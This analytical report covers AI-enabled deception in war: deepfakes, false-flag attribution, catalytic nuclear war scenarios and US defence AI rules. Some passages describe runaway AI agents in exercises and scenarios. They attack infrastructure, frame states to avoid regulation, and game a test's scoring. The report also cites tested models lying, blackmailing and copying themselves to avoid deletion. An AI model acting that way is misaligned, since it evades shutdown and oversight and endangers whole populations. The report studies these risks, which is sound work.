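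Content Credentials have sometimes failed. In 2025, Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates after a user got one of its cameras to sign an image that was not an authentic photograph. The same year, Washington Post reporters uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social media platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any indication that it was artificial.

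Even a perfect digital signature shows only where a file came from and whether anyone has changed it. O'Brien notes that an unaltered file isn't necessarily true. For example, a signed photograph could show an inflatable decoy tank. Most people in a war zone also film with ordinary phones that don't sign files, so an analyst who rejects every unsigned file would lose genuine evidence. Signed records are most useful for a military's own drones and satellites, because it controls the cameras and can treat a missing signature as a warning.

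Analysts can use detection tools, which look for traces that AI leaves in an image or voice. These tools do much worse outside the laboratory. *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, a test using fakes that circulated on social media, found that a standard measure of the accuracy of open-source detectors fell by about 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images compared with older tests. Commercial tools did better, but not as well as forensic experts. Detectors can help analysts choose which files an expert should examine first, but analysts shouldn't rely on them alone, because calling a real video of an attack fake could be as harmful as missing a fake one.

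Orders are easier to protect because the sender and recipient can agree on a procedure in advance. A unit can refuse any order that does not arrive through an approved channel with the right code, whoever seems to be giving it. An officer who receives an unusual call can ring back on a number he already has. Nuclear forces have long required authentication codes, so a convincing imitation of a president's voice would not be enough.

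Informal channels are especially vulnerable to AI impersonation. In mid-2025 someone used AI to imitate US Secretary of State Marco Rubio in voice and text messages, and contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress through the Signal app. American officials said the attempts failed. Busy officials use such apps because they are quick, but a secure system can't protect business done outside it. An enemy or an AI agent that steals a login could also send false orders through the approved channel. If jamming cuts that channel, a unit needs to know beforehand what it may do without new orders.

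Governments depend on rapid denials to counter public fakes. Ukraine responded well to a fake surrender video in 2022, partly because officials had warned some two weeks earlier that Russia might release one. People were expecting it, and Zelensky could easily show that he was still in Kyiv and still fighting.

The US Navy had a harder problem with the carrier Abraham Lincoln, because a new photograph would be the simplest proof that it wasn't burning but might help an enemy find it. Signing the photograph would show who released it but wouldn't remove that risk. The navy could release a close-up that shows no coastline or position, or invite a few trusted journalists aboard and delay the release of their location data. Either would take longer than a written denial, so the denial should go out first.

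## Could AI carry out or cause a false-flag operation?

The US Navy can refute a fake picture of a burning aircraft carrier by showing that the ship is intact. A false-flag operation is harder to expose because the attack is real and only the attacker's identity is false. People could already use AI to stage one. An AI agent could cause similar confusion by accident if a government blamed another state for something the agent did on its own. Nobody has publicly documented an AI system staging a false flag for its own ends.

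### What the deceiver has to fake

On the evening of 31 August 1939, SS men led by Alfred Naujocks seized a German radio station at Gleiwitz, near the Polish border, and broadcast a short message in Polish. Germany invaded Poland the next morning. In an affidavit to the Nuremberg tribunal, reproduced by the French history site PHDN, Naujocks said that Reinhard Heydrich, head of the security police, had ordered the attack. He also said that the Gestapo chief, Heinrich Müller, had supplied one of the prisoners he code-named "canned goods" to be left at the station.

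The SS staged another attack at a customs post, where men fired into the air and swore in broken Polish. According to HistoryNet, they left the bodies of six concentration camp inmates dressed in Polish uniforms. Naujocks also described a plan to bring journalists to the scene of a staged border attack and have the police write a report.

The SS had to fake a language, uniforms, casualties and paperwork, but it didn't have to convince a careful investigator, because Hitler had already chosen war and needed only a pretext. TracesOfWar's *Gleiwitz incident* recounts that on 22 August he told his generals he would provide an excuse for war, "credible or not", because nobody would later ask the victor whether it was true.

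The people behind the Olympic Destroyer malware had to fool experts. The malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on 9 February 2018. The Games' website went down, so visitors couldn't print their tickets, and reporters lost their wireless connection. Within days, researchers around the world found features in the code that they associated with hackers from North Korea, China and Russia, according to CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*.

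Much of this resemblance proved little about who made the malware. Talos, the security research group of the American company Cisco, noted that the malware shared 18.5% of its code with a tool used by a Chinese group, but that tool drew on Mimikatz, a password-stealing program that anyone can download. The part of Olympic Destroyer that erased files also worked much like one used by Lazarus, a North Korean group, but researchers had already published a description of the Lazarus version.

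A better clue was the "Rich header", a hidden record that Microsoft's programming software adds to a file, listing the tools that built it. The header in Olympic Destroyer exactly matched one from Lazarus, but Securelist's *The devil's in the Rich header* explains how researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that it didn't fit the rest of the file. The header described a program built with Visual Studio 6, software from 1998, but the file contained code that only the 2010 version produces. Someone had copied the header to incriminate Lazarus. The researchers also found a version of the malware with a genuine header, apparently built less than two hours after the attack on hotels in Pyeongchang. The attackers had probably been in a hurry and forgotten to forge the header.

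In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over a series of cyberattacks, and accused two of them of developing parts of Olympic Destroyer (U.S. Department of Justice, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive*, 2020). No court has tried the officers. According to the UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020), the GRU had tried to pass itself off as North Korean and Chinese hackers.

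The same two officers face charges over NotPetya, malware that spread worldwide in 2017. Talos had noticed similarities between NotPetya and Olympic Destroyer in February 2018 but couldn't tell whether they had also been planted. If the charges are right, those similarities were genuine evidence among the forged clues, and an analyst who dismissed every resemblance as planted would have wrongly rejected them.

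### How investigators name a culprit

Investigators start with technical traces. They compare the attacker's methods, choice of victims, servers and malware with those from earlier attacks. They also look for accidental clues, such as working hours that fit a particular time zone or mistakes typical of speakers of one language.

AI makes these traces easier to fake. An agent can work at any hour, and a language model can write comments in fluent Korean or imitate the style of a known hacking group. The model can also check whether a forged header fits the rest of the program. Security companies publish reports on past attacks to help defenders, but these reports also give an imitator much of the necessary detail. Before AI, investigators had an advantage because a single mistake could expose a forgery. They can now use AI to compare a new file with thousands of old ones, but a forger with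 the same tools can look for mistakes first.

Using AI can also leave a new kind of trace, because an AI company may have a record of what its customers asked a model to do. Anthropic used its own data to connect the Malaysian influence platform to a domain in Istanbul. A careful deceiver could avoid leaving such a record with a company by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own computers.

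Secret intelligence can identify an attacker when technical traces are inconclusive. An intercepted order or an informant inside the GRU is much harder to fake than a Rich header. On 24 February 2018, 15 days after the attack on the Olympics, The Washington Post reported that US officials already blamed the GRU and believed it had tried to implicate North Korea. Criminal charges followed 32 months later. Talos points out that organisations with such evidence are often the least willing to share it, because sharing it could expose their sources. A government may therefore know who attacked it long before it can persuade its allies.

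AI can search and translate intercepts faster than people can, though it may fabricate a connection between them. A bigger problem is that an agent acting on its own would leave no order to intercept and no officer to recruit as an informant. Finding no order wouldn't prove that an agent was responsible, because a state might have kept its order secret. The best evidence would be the agent's logs, which its developer may not have checked. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack.

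Political leaders then decide whether the accusation makes sense and whether to act on it. It helps to ask whether the act fits what the supposed attacker would want. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, refused to report them as a confirmed attack. As Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* recounts, he reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the false alarm.

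Asking who gains from an attack is a less dependable way to identify the culprit when AI agents could be responsible. An analyst would have struggled to guess that hundreds of agents had attacked Hugging Face to learn how a test was scored. If nobody seems to gain, an agent is worth considering, but leaders under pressure may instead invent a motive for a rival.

### Why familiar tools prove little

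Suppose someone attacks a power grid. Before examining the malware, investigators estimate a 70% chance that State A did it, a 20% chance that it was an imitator trying to frame A, and a 10% chance that it was a runaway AI agent. They then find tools that A's hackers have used before.

This sounds incriminating, but the investigators have to ask how likely the discovery would be under each explanation. A might have used new tools to hide its involvement, so they put the probability of finding the known ones at 50% if A did it. An imitator would almost certainly plant them, so the figure is 90%. A runaway agent would have no particular reason to use A's tools, so it is 10%. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching figure gives 0.35 for A, 0.18 for the imitator and 0.01 for the agent. These add up to 0.54, so:

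Probability that A did it = 0.35 ÷ 0.54 ≈ 65%

The discovery has made A slightly less likely to be the culprit. The probability that the imitator was responsible has risen from 20% to 33%, while the probability for the agent has fallen to about 2%. The table shows how one more piece of evidence would change these probabilities.

| Evidence so far | State A | Imitator | Runaway agent |
|---|---|---|---|
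| None | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| A's known tools | 65% | 33% | 2% |
| A's known tools and an intercepted order from A's headquarters | 97% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| A's known tools and a forged Rich header | 6% | 94% | 0.2% |

The example assumes a 40% chance of finding an intercept if A did it, 2% if an imitator did (who might have planted it) and 1% if an agent did. For the forged header, the assumed chances are 1%, 30% and 1%. The exact numbers matter less than the gaps between them, because evidence is useful when it is much more likely under one explanation than under the others. Evidence that is easy to plant doesn't meet that condition.

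The 10% figure for the runaway agent may be too low. An agent looking for a way into a network might download whatever attack tools it found online, including published copies of A's. If the chance of this were 50%, the agent's share would be about 9% after investigators found the tools, and A's would be about 60%. Investigators have few past cases to estimate this chance from. They should also assign some probability to a culprit nobody has thought of, which this example doesn't do.

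### An attack that nobody ordered

If a government blames State A for an attack by a runaway agent, that is misattribution rather than a false-flag operation, because nobody set out to frame A. The evidence pointing to A may even be genuine, since an agent running in a data centre in A would attack from an address there. An investigator who ruled out forgery could then become more confident, wrongly, that A was responsible.

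Cory Alpert argues in an opinion piece in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) that OpenAI's breach of Australian government servers raised, for the first time, the prospect of AI causing hostile acts without a political decision. This may be new for AI, but governments have misread intrusions by private individuals before. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into hundreds of American military computers, and some officials suspected Iraq. Investigators found the culprits, two Californian teenagers and a young Israeli who had advised them, before anyone retaliated.

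RAND tested how officials might handle a much worse case in an exercise called "Robot Insurgency", which began in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs in which players acted as the senior US officials who advise the president on national security.

The players first learned that a huge cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. There were reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through the world's networks and had begun to take over factories, but their motives remained unknown.

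Before they had this answer, the players in every run debated who was to blame, and their preferred response depended on the culprit. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also deter China from moving in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that might include China. If a runaway agent was responsible, they needed China's rapid help to lock down networks. These responses conflicted, since a government could hardly mobilise against China while working closely with it. Uncertainty about further attacks also pushed the players towards more aggressive options.

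The players therefore looked for "no-regret" measures, which would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Disconnecting a data centre that hospitals depend on could still do serious harm, but that harm would be easier to undo than a strike on China. The players also wanted a way to identify an agent's owner quickly and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack.

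The exercise shows how much depends on attribution, but not how likely such an attack is, since RAND chose to make the agents responsible. It is also limited evidence of how a real cabinet would behave. Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere, and in one run only one of the 12 players was a current or former official. RAND Europe has since run similar exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*).

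### Wars started by a third party

Cold War strategists worried that a third party might deliberately provoke a war between two nuclear powers, which they called a "catalytic" war. For example, a small state might attack one of the two and leave evidence that pointed to the other. In the RAND exercise, by contrast, nobody was trying to set the United States against China.

Many strategists considered it unworkable for a third party to provoke a nuclear war between two states. In *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, Johnson (2021) argues that technology has made this more plausible. A terrorist group that couldn't obtain a nuclear weapon might find it easier to provoke two states that already have them. Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* argues that such an operation is probably beyond less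 sophisticated groups today, but that AI will make it easier. Johnson is particularly concerned about false information during a crisis. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, he also considers attacks on early-warning satellites, radars and command systems.

His argument is strongest for a group that adds to an existing crisis. Two governments already expecting an attack may misread a false report or a radar failure that they would calmly investigate in peacetime. The argument is weaker when there is no crisis, because the group would have to fool two intelligence services, which AI can make easier, and then rely on both governments to escalate, which AI can't ensure.

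*Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (Panda, 2026) replaces Johnson's human third parties with an AI agent that earns money to pay for its own computing and so doesn't depend on one company's servers. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy analyst, thinks such "self-sovereign" AI is probably getting closer. Such an agent wouldn't need access to nuclear weapons to cause a crisis. In one of his scenarios, it pays a local militia to start fighting along a disputed border between two nuclear powers.

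In another scenario, an AI agent poses online as a human expert on one country's missiles. It builds a good record, and a rival country's intelligence service begins to follow it. During a crisis, it publishes fabricated evidence that warheads have moved to a forward base, and the rival raises its alert level. Panda admits that this scenario assumes the rival isn't using similarly capable AI tools. The operation also requires patience and money, but people running fake accounts have already done most of what it involves.

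Only one of Panda's scenarios is explicitly a false flag. Two nuclear powers are competing to regulate advanced AI, and their efforts threaten the computers an AI agent runs on. The agent attacks one power and frames the other, because governments busy with a crisis have less time to regulate it. Panda also describes a case without framing, in which a frightened government detects a runaway agent and decides that its enemy must be controlling it.

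### Would an AI want a war?

Leong's claim that AI could drag countries into war depends on an argument he doesn't spell out. It needs at least six premises:

1. The AI system has an aim that lasts beyond a single task.
2. It works out that gaining power or avoiding shutdown would help it achieve this aim.
3. It identifies people, or particular governments, as an obstacle.
4. It expects a war or crisis to remove the obstacle without destroying what it needs to keep running.
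5. It can carry out an attack, plant false clues and escape detection for long enough.
6. The victim's leaders believe the clues and retaliate against the wrong party.

The second premise rests on an old argument in AI research that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and that a system can't achieve anything once it is switched off. Some behaviour in tests is consistent with this argument. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) lists cases in which models lied to users, tried to blackmail them and attempted to copy themselves secretly to avoid deletion. Many of the best-known examples come from staged tests, so they don't show that models in ordinary use have lasting goals.

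The agents that attacked Hugging Face provide some evidence for the fifth premise, but they did not need to frame anyone. Planting a false trail that would fool an intelligence service that investigates is much harder than going unnoticed for a week.

The fourth premise is the weakest in Leong's version, in which AI outlives humanity after a nuclear war. AI runs on chips, data centres and electricity, all of which depend on human workers, and a nuclear war would destroy many of their workplaces. An AI system capable of planning the deception should be able to recognise this. Panda's version is more plausible because his agent aims only to cause a crisis, though there would be a large risk of the crisis getting worse. The agent could also misjudge that risk, as human governments have done.

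Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that people who warn of human extinction are vague about how it would happen. He contrasts their warnings with the false report about the Chinese ship, which he considers a real danger and which happened "under direct human supervision". The criticism of vagueness is fair for Leong but less so for Panda, who describes several mechanisms, although nobody has shown an AI system carrying one through to a crisis. *Computer says, "war"?* (2026), a scholarly article, also sets the singularity aside and concentrates on existing AI that influences whether and when states go to war.

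AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* challenges the last premise, arguing that political leaders are too confident in their own judgement to hand a nuclear decision to a machine or follow its advice blindly. They probably are, but a false flag could still deceive leaders who don't trust AI if they trust evidence that it has forged, perhaps without knowing that AI was involved. A better reason to doubt the premise is that leaders often hesitate before going to war even when they know who attacked them.

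There is no public record of an AI initiating a false-flag operation. The nearest case is the AISI test in which an agent hid who was acting by posing as several invented people, but it didn't try to make a real person, company or state look guilty. A successful false flag would be recorded as somebody else's attack. That is a reason to keep an agent's logs and re-examine puzzling cases, but it isn't evidence that one has happened.

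### How certain must a government be?

American prosecutors would have to prove their case against the GRU officers beyond reasonable doubt, but intelligence agencies use a different standard. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre blamed the GRU "with high confidence", according to SecurityWeek. That phrase normally describes the quality of the evidence and doesn't mean a fixed probability.

International law does not set a percentage for how certain a state must be about who attacked it before it retaliates. The legal scholar Mary Ellen O'Connell has proposed that a state using force in self-defence should have "clear and convincing" evidence, a standard between the balance of probabilities and proof beyond reasonable doubt. In October 2001, NATO's secretary general similarly called the evidence against al-Qaeda "clear and compelling". The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 study by international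 lawyers of how existing law applies to cyber operations, bases its standard on what a reasonable state would have concluded with the information available at the time. This standard is more practical in an emergency, but it gives a frightened government more room for error.

The International Court of Justice has considered evidence similar to the familiar tools in the invented example. In April 1988 a mine damaged an American frigate, the Samuel B. Roberts, in the Persian Gulf. Divers found other mines nearby with serial numbers that matched Iranian stock, and four days after the explosion the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms. Iran and Iraq were at war, and both had laid mines. In 2003 the court called the evidence against Iran "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and ruled that the American attacks were not lawful self-defence.

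The location of the computers would be especially weak evidence that a state was responsible for a runaway agent's attack. In 2015, a United Nations group of government experts agreed that tracing an attack to a state's territory or infrastructure may not be enough to attribute it to that state, and that governments should substantiate their accusations. If a private company's agent attacked from a data centre in Virginia, investigators would still need to show that the US government directed or controlled the agent before attributing the attack to the United States.

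The proof required should also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. With the 65% probability in the example, a government could reasonably strengthen its defences, cut suspicious connections and demand A's help with the investigation. If it bombed A, there would be about a one in three chance that it had attacked the wrong party. Even at 97%, the government should check whether the intercepted order that raised the probability could be a forgery.

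If the attack on its power grid is still killing people, a government may have to act within hours, before that check is finished, but it can disconnect the affected systems without knowing who is responsible. Once the attack has stopped, the government has much less reason to retaliate before investigators have obtained the logs.

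## What rules has the US defence department set?

Rules requiring the US armed forces to keep records, test systems and preserve human judgement are spread across several documents, the strictest of which applies only to weapons. In 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began rewriting these rules while pressing its staff to adopt AI faster.

### What the weapons directive requires

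The US defence department's main published rule is *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target. A weapon could comply if a commander decides where, when and against what kind of target to launch it, and software then selects and attacks the individual targets.

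This wording has not changed since 2012, and CNAS (2023) calls it a central part of the American position in United Nations talks. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises the department for missing a chance to make it clearer. Some flexibility is sensible, because a ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile, while a drone hunting trucks can stay in the air for an hour. But an official reviewing a new drone can't tell from the phrase how much judgement is enough.

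The testing rules require developers to run trials against an opponent who tries to fool the weapon, and to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning things the system does that nobody designed. Before fielding the weapon, developers must show that they can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. The weapon must give operators clear feedback on its status and a clear way to switch its functions on and off.

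Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first review and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. The officials check the limits on time and area, the risk to people and objects that aren't targets, and the legal review. If developers substantially change the algorithms or the intended targets, the weapon needs a new review.

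According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the directive does not cover science and technology work, such as early research, and that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Horowitz, who co-wrote the paper on the automation-bias experiment, was then the Pentagon official in charge of policy on emerging capabilities.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not mention the human-judgement or testing requirements, so a weapon needed urgently could skip review by the three officials but would still have to pass its tests.

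### What the directive leaves out

The directive explicitly excludes autonomous cyber capabilities. It also excludes mines, unarmed vehicles and aircraft, and anything that is not a weapon system. The table shows how the directive's text applies to six kinds of system.

| System | Does the directive apply? | Is senior review required? |
|---|---|---|
| Armed drone that selects targets by itself | Yes | Yes, twice |
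| Armed drone that homes in on a target its operator selected | Yes | No |
| Ship's gun that selects incoming missiles while the crew supervises | Yes | No |
| Separate software that proposes targets to a commander | Probably not | No |
| Chatbot that an intelligence analyst uses | No | No |
| AI agent that breaks into computer networks | No | No |

The fourth row is uncertain because the directive uses the Pentagon dictionary's definition of "weapon system", which includes the equipment a weapon needs to be self-sufficient. A lawyer could argue that this equipment includes targeting software, particularly if the software sends orders directly to a launcher. The directive also lists finding and prioritising targets among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon. CSIS's proposed wider definition would remove this uncertainty.

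Because of the cyber exclusion, an agent able to break into a foreign power station's network needs no approval under the directive, while a drone that chooses which truck to attack needs approval twice. Offensive cyber operations have a separate approval process, but much of it is classified, so outsiders can't tell whether it requires testing agents for unauthorised behaviour.

The directive also applies only to the defence department. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out that it does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad. Human Rights Watch adds that the United States loses exclusive control of any autonomous weapon it sells to another country. Under the directive, such sales go through the ordinary export process.

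### The January strategy and the dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026 the department announced that it would become "an 'AI-first' warfighting force", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told an audience at SpaceX that committees were taking months or years to make decisions, and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what its users want. In that remark, he didn't distinguish between software that schedules maintenance, for which the claim may be true, and an agent with access to weapons, whose imperfect alignment could lead to a war.

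The strategy also told officials to write "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts within 180 days. This conflicted with Anthropic's terms, which barred the use of its Claude models in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The company refused to drop these limits. The department, which wanted to use the models for "all lawful purposes", designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. That label is meant for suppliers through which an adversary could sabotage or spy on government systems.

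Anthropic objected to only some military uses of its technology. According to NDTV, its tools were on the Pentagon's classified networks and US forces used them in operations against Iran. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the technology was not yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons", and the company wanted humans to make the final decision to use force.

The department replied that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. A unit that has planned around a model could be in trouble if the company objected halfway through an operation. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, also said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the two sides disagreed mainly about who could hold the military to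 those limits.

Limiting autonomous weapons to "lawful" use is a weak restriction, because no American law bans them and the department can change its own policy, Directive 3000.09, by itself. This is the best argument for putting limits in a contract, but a contract binds only one supplier, and the department can buy from another that demands fewer restrictions. Voters also can't remove a company's executives. Vinh Nguyen, a former responsible-AI chief at the National Security Agency who wrote part of the Council's assessment, thinks Congress should set the limits. The title of the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) indicates that a Senate panel has since approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but a committee vote doesn't make them law.

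Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. These rulings determined only what could stay in force during the litigation. The Council on Foreign Relations was still describing a legal battle on 9 June.

### When AI starts the action

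In April 2026 the Pentagon made an unannounced revision to its joint targeting doctrine, the official guidance on how US forces decide what to attack. Bloomberg obtained the document and reported on it in June, in an article that NDTV republished. A new chapter on the future describes current practice as having a human in the loop who initiates actions, and predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

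The first of these changes would move people from in the loop to on the loop, and the second could take them out of it. The doctrine describes both as future changes but does not put them into effect. An attack drone that selected its own targets would still need senior review under Directive 3000.09, or a waiver of that review. However, planners and manufacturers can see from the doctrine what the department expects to want.

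The document also warns that commanders remain responsible for following the law of war and that the military must avoid relying too much on AI "without human oversight". It says AI-enhanced decisions require "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them. It also suggests that AI could corroborate information about a target by comparing data from several platforms. This helps only if the platforms observed the target independently.

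The new doctrine contains more about protecting civilians. The department approved it within weeks of announcing an investigation into a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed an estimated 120 children. Better automated checks could save lives. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that software might compare a proposed target with public maps and flag anything odd for a person to examine. This modest use of AI would give the reviewer information that may be missing from the targeting file.

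When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This statement doesn't contradict the chapter, because it describes present practice and the chapter describes a possible future. But the official did not say which decisions count as critical. The claim about selecting targets also holds only if "AI" is read narrowly, since Directive 3000.09 explicitly provides for defensive weapons that select their own targets under supervision.

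The Pentagon made the same promise when it launched its Agent Network in June. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said the network would keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". The network advises people and does not fire weapons itself, so it probably falls in the uncertain fourth row of the table. Keeping the promise may therefore depend on how the department chooses to run the network, without a senior review to check that it is kept.

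Hegseth also bases his case for autonomy on the pace of war. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports his view that war is changing faster than "the process to support it", and gives an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. That is a strong argument for buying drones but a weaker one for removing people from decisions, because human pilots fly most of those drones and choose their targets. Autonomy is more clearly useful when jamming cuts the radio link or when missiles arrive faster than a crew can react. For missile defence, the directive already lets a supervised weapon select its targets without senior review.

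### NSPM-11 and the overdue directive

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It replaces a Biden administration memorandum and orders the defence department and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It applies to AI in general, including the chatbots and software agents that Directive 3000.09 leaves out.

All AI that these agencies adopt must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines a system as controllable if people can monitor its actions and their results, and can correct it when necessary. This resembles effective human control but is less demanding, because it doesn't require the person monitoring the system to understand it or to have enough time. For example, an officer who approves forty targets in an hour can still monitor the results and correct the system afterwards.

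The memorandum also responds to the dispute with Anthropic. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Nguyen calls this a ban on "kill switches". It protects a unit from losing its software in combat, but it could also delay a company from shutting down a model that it discovers is misbehaving on a military network, so the government would need someone on duty who can authorise a shutdown at once. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

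EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from an American privacy group, criticises the safeguards, saying that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. Nguyen sees the memorandum as an attempt to pursue speed and safety together. Much of its effect depends on documents that it ordered officials to prepare within 120 days: standard methods for testing AI, a training curriculum and a risk-management strategy. The memorandum also has a classified annex.

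The most important of these documents for weapons is a new version of Directive 3000.09. Under the memorandum, Hegseth had 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it and was required to review it every year. It was still pending on 24 July, when Tan called for clearer definitions. Neither a new text nor a news report of one had surfaced by early December. The department may have missed the deadline or issued the directive without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The 2023 version is the latest available to the public.

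An update could help by specifying when targeting software counts as part of a weapon and what an agent must do when it encounters a restriction. It could also weaken the old text, for example by exempting more weapons from senior review. NSPM-11 could support either outcome, since it calls for systems that respect the chain of command and also for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

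### A new command, and fewer people to check its weapons

On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would help the armed forces obtain large numbers of cheap drones and robots. A four-star officer would lead it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the team setting it up, Project Agincourt, wants the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Under its memo of 30 November, the team had to consult Congress by the end of the year and propose a commander by 7 January.

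Vincent writes that a new combatant command requires authorisation in law, but the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says that the president can create one under existing law and must notify Congress within 60 days, as happened with Space Command in 2019. The article seems right because it cites the statute. But the commander would need Senate confirmation, and the budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. According to the November memo, the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

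The Senate Armed Services Committee has a similar plan, for a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own authority to run operational tests. The command's knowledge of its drones could help it test them well. But an independent office would need to check its results, because its mission would be to get drones to troops quickly and a failed test would delay that.

Directive 3000.09 relies on the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, to set standards for realistic tests and to decide what data the military should collect once a weapon is in use. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that he projected savings of $300 million a year and that staffing later recovered in part. The Government Accountability Office (GAO),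 which audits the government for Congress, warns that the office will struggle to oversee testing if the shortage continues. The cuts could therefore weaken the directive even if its text stays the same.

The Pentagon's office for responsible AI is also short of staff. It had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan were unfinished in April, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

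GAO also surveyed officials in charge of ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ reports that four said their project's requirements did not match the department's responsible-AI guidelines, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Most had taken at least first steps to follow the guidelines, and some projects were at an early stage. Ten projects are too few to show how common these problems are across the department. The answers about monitoring are still worrying, because officials usually have to plan and fund it before a system goes into use. The guidelines come from a 2021 memo and are not binding, as Alissa Czyz, the director of the GAO review, pointed out.

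Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Oliverio that responsible AI should be considered "the same as operationally effective AI". He has a point, since a commander who can't tell when to trust a tool gains little from getting it quickly. Hegseth's argument for speed is strongest when a test takes too long for the danger it might reveal, but a blanket cut in the number of testers doesn't separate those tests from the ones worth the time.

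### Would the rules have caught the failure?

These rules probably would not have stopped the false intelligence report about the Chinese ship. Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply to an analyst's chatbot. The department's 2020 AI principles call for auditable methods and data sources, but they don't require anyone to check a particular claim. NSPM-11, issued after the incident, orders training and testing that might have taught the analyst to distrust the chatbot's answer, but nothing in its published text would have required a reviewer to check the ship's manifest.

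The department's software rules already provide a better approach. Under an instruction that took effect on 8 September, programmers must treat AI-written code as "unverified input", and a person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical for safety or security. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that teams must also record which models and versions they used. The department could apply the same rule to intelligence by treating a chatbot's claim as unverified until a person has found it in the original source.

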